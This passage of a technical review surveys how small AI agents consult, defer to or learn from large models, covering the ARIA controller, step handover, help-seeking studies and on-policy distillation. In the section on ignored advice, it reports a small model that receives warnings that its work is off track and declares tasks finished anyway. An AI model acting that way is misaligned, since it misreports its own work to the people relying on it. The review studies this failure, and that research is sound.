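The main problem in the trial was that clinicians relied too little on the tool's advice, and such a learner would face the same problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians may have good reason to distrust alerts in general. When independent researchers tested the widely used Epic sepsis model, only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the intensive care review.

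Unjustified refusals are as much of a problem for a learner as automatic agreement. Officers rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, but the experts rated all but 82 pieces of advice safe and appropriate. At least 150 of the rejections (65%) were therefore of advice the experts had approved. A system that treated every rejection as a correction would have learned from these officers to withhold advice that was mostly good.

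## Small agents that consult or learn from large models

A large language model can help a small one in three ways. In routing, the large model does all or part of the task in place of the small one. In consultation, the large model gives advice and the small model keeps acting. In teaching, the small model changes its policy, so it acts differently even without help.

Only teaching makes the small model better at the task. A trained router or consultation rule learns only when to consult the large model. If the connection to the large model fails, a small model that relied on routing or advice returns to its original level, while a taught one keeps what it learned.

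### A controller that learns when to ask

ARIA, the controller that Sowietzki and colleagues tested on software repair, learns only when to consult a large model. The small model, Gemini 3 Flash set to low reasoning effort, does the work, and the large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro set to high effort, advises it. Neither model changes. ARIA decides whether to consult before the small model gets its next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the small model submits its result. It can consult at most four times per task. When consulted, the large model reads the full history and writes an assessment with recommended next steps, but it cannot run commands or submit an answer.

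ARIA describes each decision point by three facts:

- position: the first decision point, the second or third, a later one, or the one before submission
- evidence: no output so far, output without an error, or output with an error
- history: whether the large model has already given advice

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. The small model's own confidence is not used, because language models are poor at locating their own mistakes.

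After each training run, every decision in it receives a return:

return = success (1 or 0) − κ × consultations from that decision onwards

Here κ is the charge for one consultation, about 0.029 on the software tasks. If a run consults twice and succeeds, the first consultation receives 1 − 2 × 0.029 = 0.94 and the second receives 0.97. If the run fails, they receive −0.06 and −0.03. This charge reflects what advice costs, unlike the price attached to the learned expert share.

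The learning method, Monte Carlo control, averages the returns for each action in each state. Suppose that in one state, 6 of 10 runs succeeded after ARIA consulted and 4 of 10 after it stayed silent, with no other consultations. The average returns are 0.57 and 0.40, so ARIA will consult there. In general, one extra consultation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.9 percentage points. During training, ARIA chooses at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, so it keeps trying both actions. Sowietzki and colleagues freeze the table after about 150 runs, so ARIA does not learn during use.

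### What good timing is worth

The main test used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Consultation at random times | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| The system's own language model decides when to consult | 29.3% | $15.77 |
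| RouteLLM: picks one of the models before the start | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| Consultation at every opportunity, up to 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Fixed rule: consult at the start, at the end and when progress stalls | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| AutoMix: the large model redoes tasks that fail a self-check | 52.0% | $59.68 |
| Consultation at every opportunity, up to 10 | 54.7% | $27.81 |
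| Large model alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

Random timing used 2.53 consultations per task and ARIA used 2.78, so the 20-point gap between them is mostly due to timing. But on YRC-Bench, random handovers often did as well as more sophisticated rules.

Choosing a model before starting a task worked badly. At ARIA's cost of $22.09, sending a random 31% of the tasks to the large model would be expected to solve about 32% of all tasks. RouteLLM cost more and solved slightly fewer. *SWE-Router* explains that choosing in advance is hard because, of two similar bug reports, one may need only a typo fixed and the other a major rewrite. Its router therefore lets the cheap model work for a few turns before deciding whether to switch.

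Much of ARIA's advantage seems to come from saving consultations for the end. It made 53.5% of its calls just before submission, and all three tables trained for these tasks prescribe a consultation at that point even when the latest output shows no error. The random choices during training allow a direct estimate of the benefit. A consultation raised success by 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 85) when the small model was about to submit, had seen no error and had not yet received advice. A system that consults at every opportunity probably uses up its four calls too early.

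With ten calls, the same crude rule solved more tasks than ARIA for $5.72 more, or about $1.70 per additional repair. The rule is therefore the better choice for anyone who values a repair at more than that. Sowietzki and colleagues did not test a rule that consults only before submission. Such a rule might achieve much of ARIA's gain without any learning.

Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1's command-line tasks, ARIA solved 34.7%, compared with 21.3% for the small model and 51.3% for the large one. The fixed rule also solved 34.7% but cost 10% more. On τ²-bench's telecom customer service tasks, ARIA solved 93.3% for $7.77, the small model 72.5% for $5.07, and the large model 98.3% for $22.50. Most of the useful advice on the telecom tasks came in the middle of the conversation, so a policy learned on one kind of work may not suit another.

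The software results also depend on a benchmark that was already unreliable for comparing the best models. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, or about a sixth of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the tests reject correct solutions. All the models OpenAI tested had also seen some of the problems in training. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, is ARIA's small model, and it recited the original fix for one problem when given only its identifier. The success rates in the table are therefore poor measures of skill. The comparison between random and learned timing is less affected because both use the same models and tasks, but advice may sometimes have worked by passing on a remembered solution.

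### Ignored advice

When the small model worked without advice, 86% of its failures were mainly due to poor checking of the result. With ARIA, this share fell to 34%, and in another 58% of failures the small model received relevant advice but did not act on it. Typically, the large model warned before submission that the work was off track, and the small model declared the task finished anyway.

The number of runs with ignored warnings also rose, from about 16 of 150 with random timing to about 44 of 150 with ARIA. The share would have risen even without this increase, because ARIA removes other failures. Another language model classified the runs, and human reviewers agreed with it on only 7 of 10 ARIA runs. Following the warnings would not have fixed all 44 runs, because that would have raised success to 77%, well above what the large model achieves alone.

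The Nairobi clinicians who rejected sound advice could see their patients, so they had information the software lacked. Gemini 3 Flash has no such advantage when it fails to use sound advice, because its adviser is given the same history. Better timing of the advice cannot solve this problem. A designer can either train the small model to use advice or let the large model carry out the step itself.

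### Handing over single steps

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. At every step, a small neural network estimates the risk that the small model will fail the task if it continues. The estimate is based on 15 numbers, including the small model's uncertainty, how much its candidate actions differ and how a simple checking program scores them. If the risk is high enough, the large model chooses the next action.

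The threshold follows from the costs. If the small model continues, the expected cost is its own fee plus the risk times the penalty for failure. The large model costs only its fee, because the rule assumes that it succeeds. Handing over therefore pays when

risk > (large model's fee − small model's fee) / penalty for failure

With fees of 1 and 0.1 and a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.3. This threshold works only if about 30% of cases with a predicted risk of 30% actually fail, so training penalises the squared error of the predictions. Training also gives extra weight to the worst runs, in which tools fail or outputs are incomplete.

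The following results are averages over four small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | With handovers | Steps by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Not given here | 94.3% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% |

On TerminalBench, a simple rule had to use the large model for 66.0% of steps to be about as reliable. These percentages are not comparable with ARIA's. In Sowietzki and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, even Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51.3% of tasks, so the two test setups must differ greatly.

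The training data for the risk estimate label every step of a failed run as risky, including the harmless steps before the mistake, and do not show whether the large model would have done better. The network can therefore recognise runs that are likely to fail, but not necessarily the steps where help would change the result.

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the learner's uncertainty to decide when to consult a language model. The learner is a small policy network trained on Frozen Lake. At each step, the system runs the network 100 times with random parts switched off, then adds up how much the runs disagree and how undecided each one is. If the total exceeds a threshold, the language model receives the situation and the policy's proposed move, and can replace that move.

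On new 8 × 8 maps, the size used in training, the combined system did no better than the policy alone, whichever language model it used. The policy alone reached the goal in 79% of episodes, and the combination with a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 71%. On 4 × 4 maps, the same policy never reached the goal alone, but it succeeded in 95% of episodes when combined with a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters.

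That last result does not show that uncertainty is a good signal for when to ask, because on the smaller maps the system consulted the language model at every step and never had to tell safe moves from doubtful ones. The figures for language models acting alone come from the same-size maps, so it is unclear how much the small policy's suggestions contributed to the success.

As with deferral to clinicians, the decision to ask for help should depend on whether help would improve the result as well as on the learner's uncertainty. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule is to ask when the probability of improvement is above a threshold. Its algorithm estimates this probability and adjusts the threshold as it runs. The system can find out whether help improves a result only by asking for it, so the algorithm also asks at random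 in, say, 10% of cases below the threshold.

Suppose the designer wants the system to miss at most 10% of the cases in which help would be useful. Each useful random check below the threshold lowers it by eight small steps, and each useful request above it raises the threshold by a tenth of a step. The two movements balance when the system misses 10% of the useful cases.

### Whether language models know when to ask

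All these rules take the decision away from the language model. The model could instead make the decision itself, but the evidence on how it does so looks contradictory. In the ARIA experiments, the coordinating language model requested advice too rarely and too late. It averaged 0.41 requests per software task, compared with ARIA's 2.78, and made 77% of them in the last third of the task.

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, found the opposite. They gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, with a fifth option to consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and consulting deducted points. By the same rule as in learning to defer, a model that maximises its score asks an expert who is right 80% of the time, at a penalty of 0.1 points,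 whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, asking always scores worse than answering, because even a correct expert answer leaves the model at −0.5 or lower, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0. All seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider comparison of 46 models, at least 16 asked on more than half of the questions at that penalty.

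Two other studies help explain the difference. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39.3%, and the other three models did worse. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% or asked about more than 36.2% of the missing facts. By contrast, the models that Kiyani and colleagues tested tended to ask more than necessary. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided for itself when to ask, it requested far more help than their algorithm did and missed about as many cases in which help was useful, or more.

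| Study | Form of the choice | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | One question, with asking as one of five listed options | Too often |
| Kiyani and colleagues | One problem at a time, with or without help | Too often |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Long task, with the adviser as one of several agents that could act next | Too rarely, and late |
| Trinh and colleagues | Long task with gaps that appear along the way | Too rarely |

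The task therefore seems to explain much of the difference. Models ask for help too often when the prompt offers the option with each problem, and too rarely when they have to recognise the need themselves and interrupt ongoing work. The prompt's wording also affects how often they ask. Adding only that the expert replies after 0 seconds, at no cost, increased requests by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points in five of the seven models You and colleagues tested. Introducing a price of 0.1 points raised requests by at least 12 percentage points in four models, possibly because mentioning the price drew attention to the option.

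This explanation remains a hypothesis, because no study has given the same model both kinds of task. The studies also used different models, and those in You and colleagues' main experiment were mostly small and answered without reasoning first. But even within the Gemini family, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked too often about single problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about barely a third of the missing facts in the programming tasks.

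Both errors may also stem from the same weak response to the value of help. The models ask for help more often when they are less confident. But when You and colleagues raised the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% while consultation was free, the request rate changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Maximising the score would have required an increase of 42 to 72 points.

Applying the decision rule outside the model works better than doing the calculation for the model and putting the result in the prompt. Supplying the result helped models choose between two options in a purely numerical test. But when they also had to answer science questions, a table of expected scores lowered the accuracy of their answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one test. Applying the same rule outside the model left the answers unchanged and gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The rule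 worked as well with the model's average accuracy as with its confidence in each answer.

Training can improve the decision too. In experiments by You and colleagues, fine-tuning removed 59% to 87% of the points lost through bad choices on new questions with similar prices. However, the models became less consistent across situations where asking was equally valuable. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so at least some of what it learned was general.

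### Teaching the small model

Teaching and consultation can be combined. SWE-Protégé, by Kon, Pradeep and colleagues (2026), trains a small software agent to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance it gets. This training targets both the poorly timed consultation and the ignored advice seen in the ARIA experiments. ARIA, by contrast, changes neither model, so, as Sowietzki and colleagues point out, it can be used with commercial models whose parameters the designer cannot change.

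A simpler way to teach the small model is to train it on traces, or recordings, of the large model at work. This is behavioural cloning, which is usually weak in situations the traces don't cover. Hemadri and colleagues partly correct this before they train their router. They first clone successful runs of the large model, some with artificial tool failures. The clone then proposes several actions in each recorded situation, and further training makes the better ones, or a recovery action from the large model, more probable than the worse ones. The small model is thus trained on its own bad choices as well as the large model's good ones, but the training doesn't include what would have happened after those bad choices.

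On-policy distillation goes further by training the small model (the student) on its own complete attempts at a task. At each step of an attempt, the large model (the teacher) assigns a probability to every possible word or action, and training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is DAgger's idea with richer labels, since the expert in DAgger names only one action at each step.

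Designers often combine the two methods by cloning traces first and distilling afterwards. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests how much the first stage matters, using mathematics problems. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 33.0% after training on the teacher's own long solutions and 53.2% after training on short solutions from elsewhere. Distillation raised these scores to 64.9% and 65.1% respectively, almost erasing the difference, at least for this size of student.

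*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compares fresh attempts, which the student produces during training, with attempts it produces once, before training. The old attempts work better when the teacher and student initially write very differently. As the student's text gets longer, it can turn into something the teacher would never write, and the teacher's ratings then become less useful.

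### When a student overtakes its teacher

A student that imitates its teacher can surpass the teacher during training and then lose some of the gain. In *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma student started at 16.5% success on ALFWorld, while its much larger teacher scored 68.9%. During distillation, the student rose to 82.8%, then fell back to 73.7%. The same rise and fall occurred in 9 of 11 runs with different models, benchmarks and versions of the method.

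For example, suppose a task requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it completes 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of tasks. The student initially gets the first right 99% of the time but the second only 10%, so it completes 10%. If distillation quickly raises its accuracy on the second to 83% while the first is still near 99%, the student completes 0.99 × 0.83 = 82%. Further training then lowers its accuracy on the first to 83%, and its completion rate falls to 69%, the same as the teacher's.

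The decline follows directly from the training rule. For each option, the push on the student's preference is

student's probability − teacher's probability

When the number is positive, training lowers the option's probability, whether or not the option led to success. In one task, the student had to heat an apple. At the start, it almost never went to the microwave, and training raised the probability of that step to 87%. But the student already chose the correct command to heat the apple 82% of the time, and the teacher gave that command a probability of only 7.6%, so over the same period training lowered the student's probability to 58%.

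At their best, the two ALFWorld students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and over 93% of those the teachers usually solved. Most of the later losses were on tasks the teachers usually failed. Stopping early does not preserve all the gains, because success peaks at different times for different kinds of task. The Gemma student's success at examining objects under a lamp (the "Look" tasks) peaked after 15 updates, then fell from 74.2% to 28.0%. Its success at cooling and heating objects peaked after 30 updates and held.

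Zhong and colleagues' remedy uses the student's own results to determine when to disregard the teacher. If a run succeeds and the teacher gives an action a lower probability than the student does, training ignores the teacher's rating of that action. It also pushes the action's probability back up if it falls below 50%. In all other cases, the student continues to learn from the teacher. Across two model families and three benchmarks, final success was up to 15.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation, and students finished up to 20.0 points above their teachers. The method needs a reliable signal of success, and it protects every such action in a successful run, including any that were useless or lucky.

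### What holds a student back

In *Solving Without Stopping*, no student model became more accurate than the teacher, which had 8 billion parameters. When teacher and student both answered without long reasoning, the student with 4 billion parameters reached 92% of the teacher's accuracy, the one with 1.7 billion reached 74% and the one with 0.6 billion reached 55%. In all 27 comparisons, a single attempt after distillation succeeded less often than the best of 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. Distillation mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

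With long reasoning, the smaller students also increasingly failed to finish their reasoning. The smallest finished in 61% of training responses before distillation, but in only 2% late in training. The teacher supported stopping where the student already stopped, but in responses that ran on, it almost never gave stopping a probability above one in ten million, so the student received no training signal about where to stop. Often the student wrote down the right value and then kept going until it reached the length limit.

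Size alone cannot explain why these student models fell short when those of Zhong and colleagues did not, because one of theirs had only 2 billion parameters. The ALFWorld teachers failed many tasks, so the student's own strengths could make a difference. In mathematics, the small students probably had few strengths that their teacher lacked.

Facts missing from the small model are another obstacle. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports synthetic tests with four models in which students' accuracy on a procedure rose from near zero to above 95%. When the answer depended on a fact that only the teacher had learned, accuracy did not exceed about 30%. The teacher gave the correct digits high probability, but the student did not distinguish them from the other candidates. For such facts, it makes more sense to consult the large model when they are needed,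 or to train the small model on text that contains them.

A stronger teacher does not always help. In experiments reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), two teachers of the same size performed about equally well, but a student consistently learned more from the one whose way of reasoning was closer to its own. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students improve quickly at first with teachers that are easy to imitate, then plateau. The best teacher in its tests was more capable than the student but close enough for the student to imitate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can learn more from short solutions by smaller teachers than from long ones by larger teachers.

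Successful teaching also changes when the small model should ask for help. A router trained on the small model's earlier failures will hand over steps to the large model that the small one can now manage. Hemadri and colleagues avoid this by training the router only after the small model has stopped changing. If the small model keeps learning while in use, the system has to keep measuring when help is worthwhile, for instance with random checks like those of Kiyani and colleagues.
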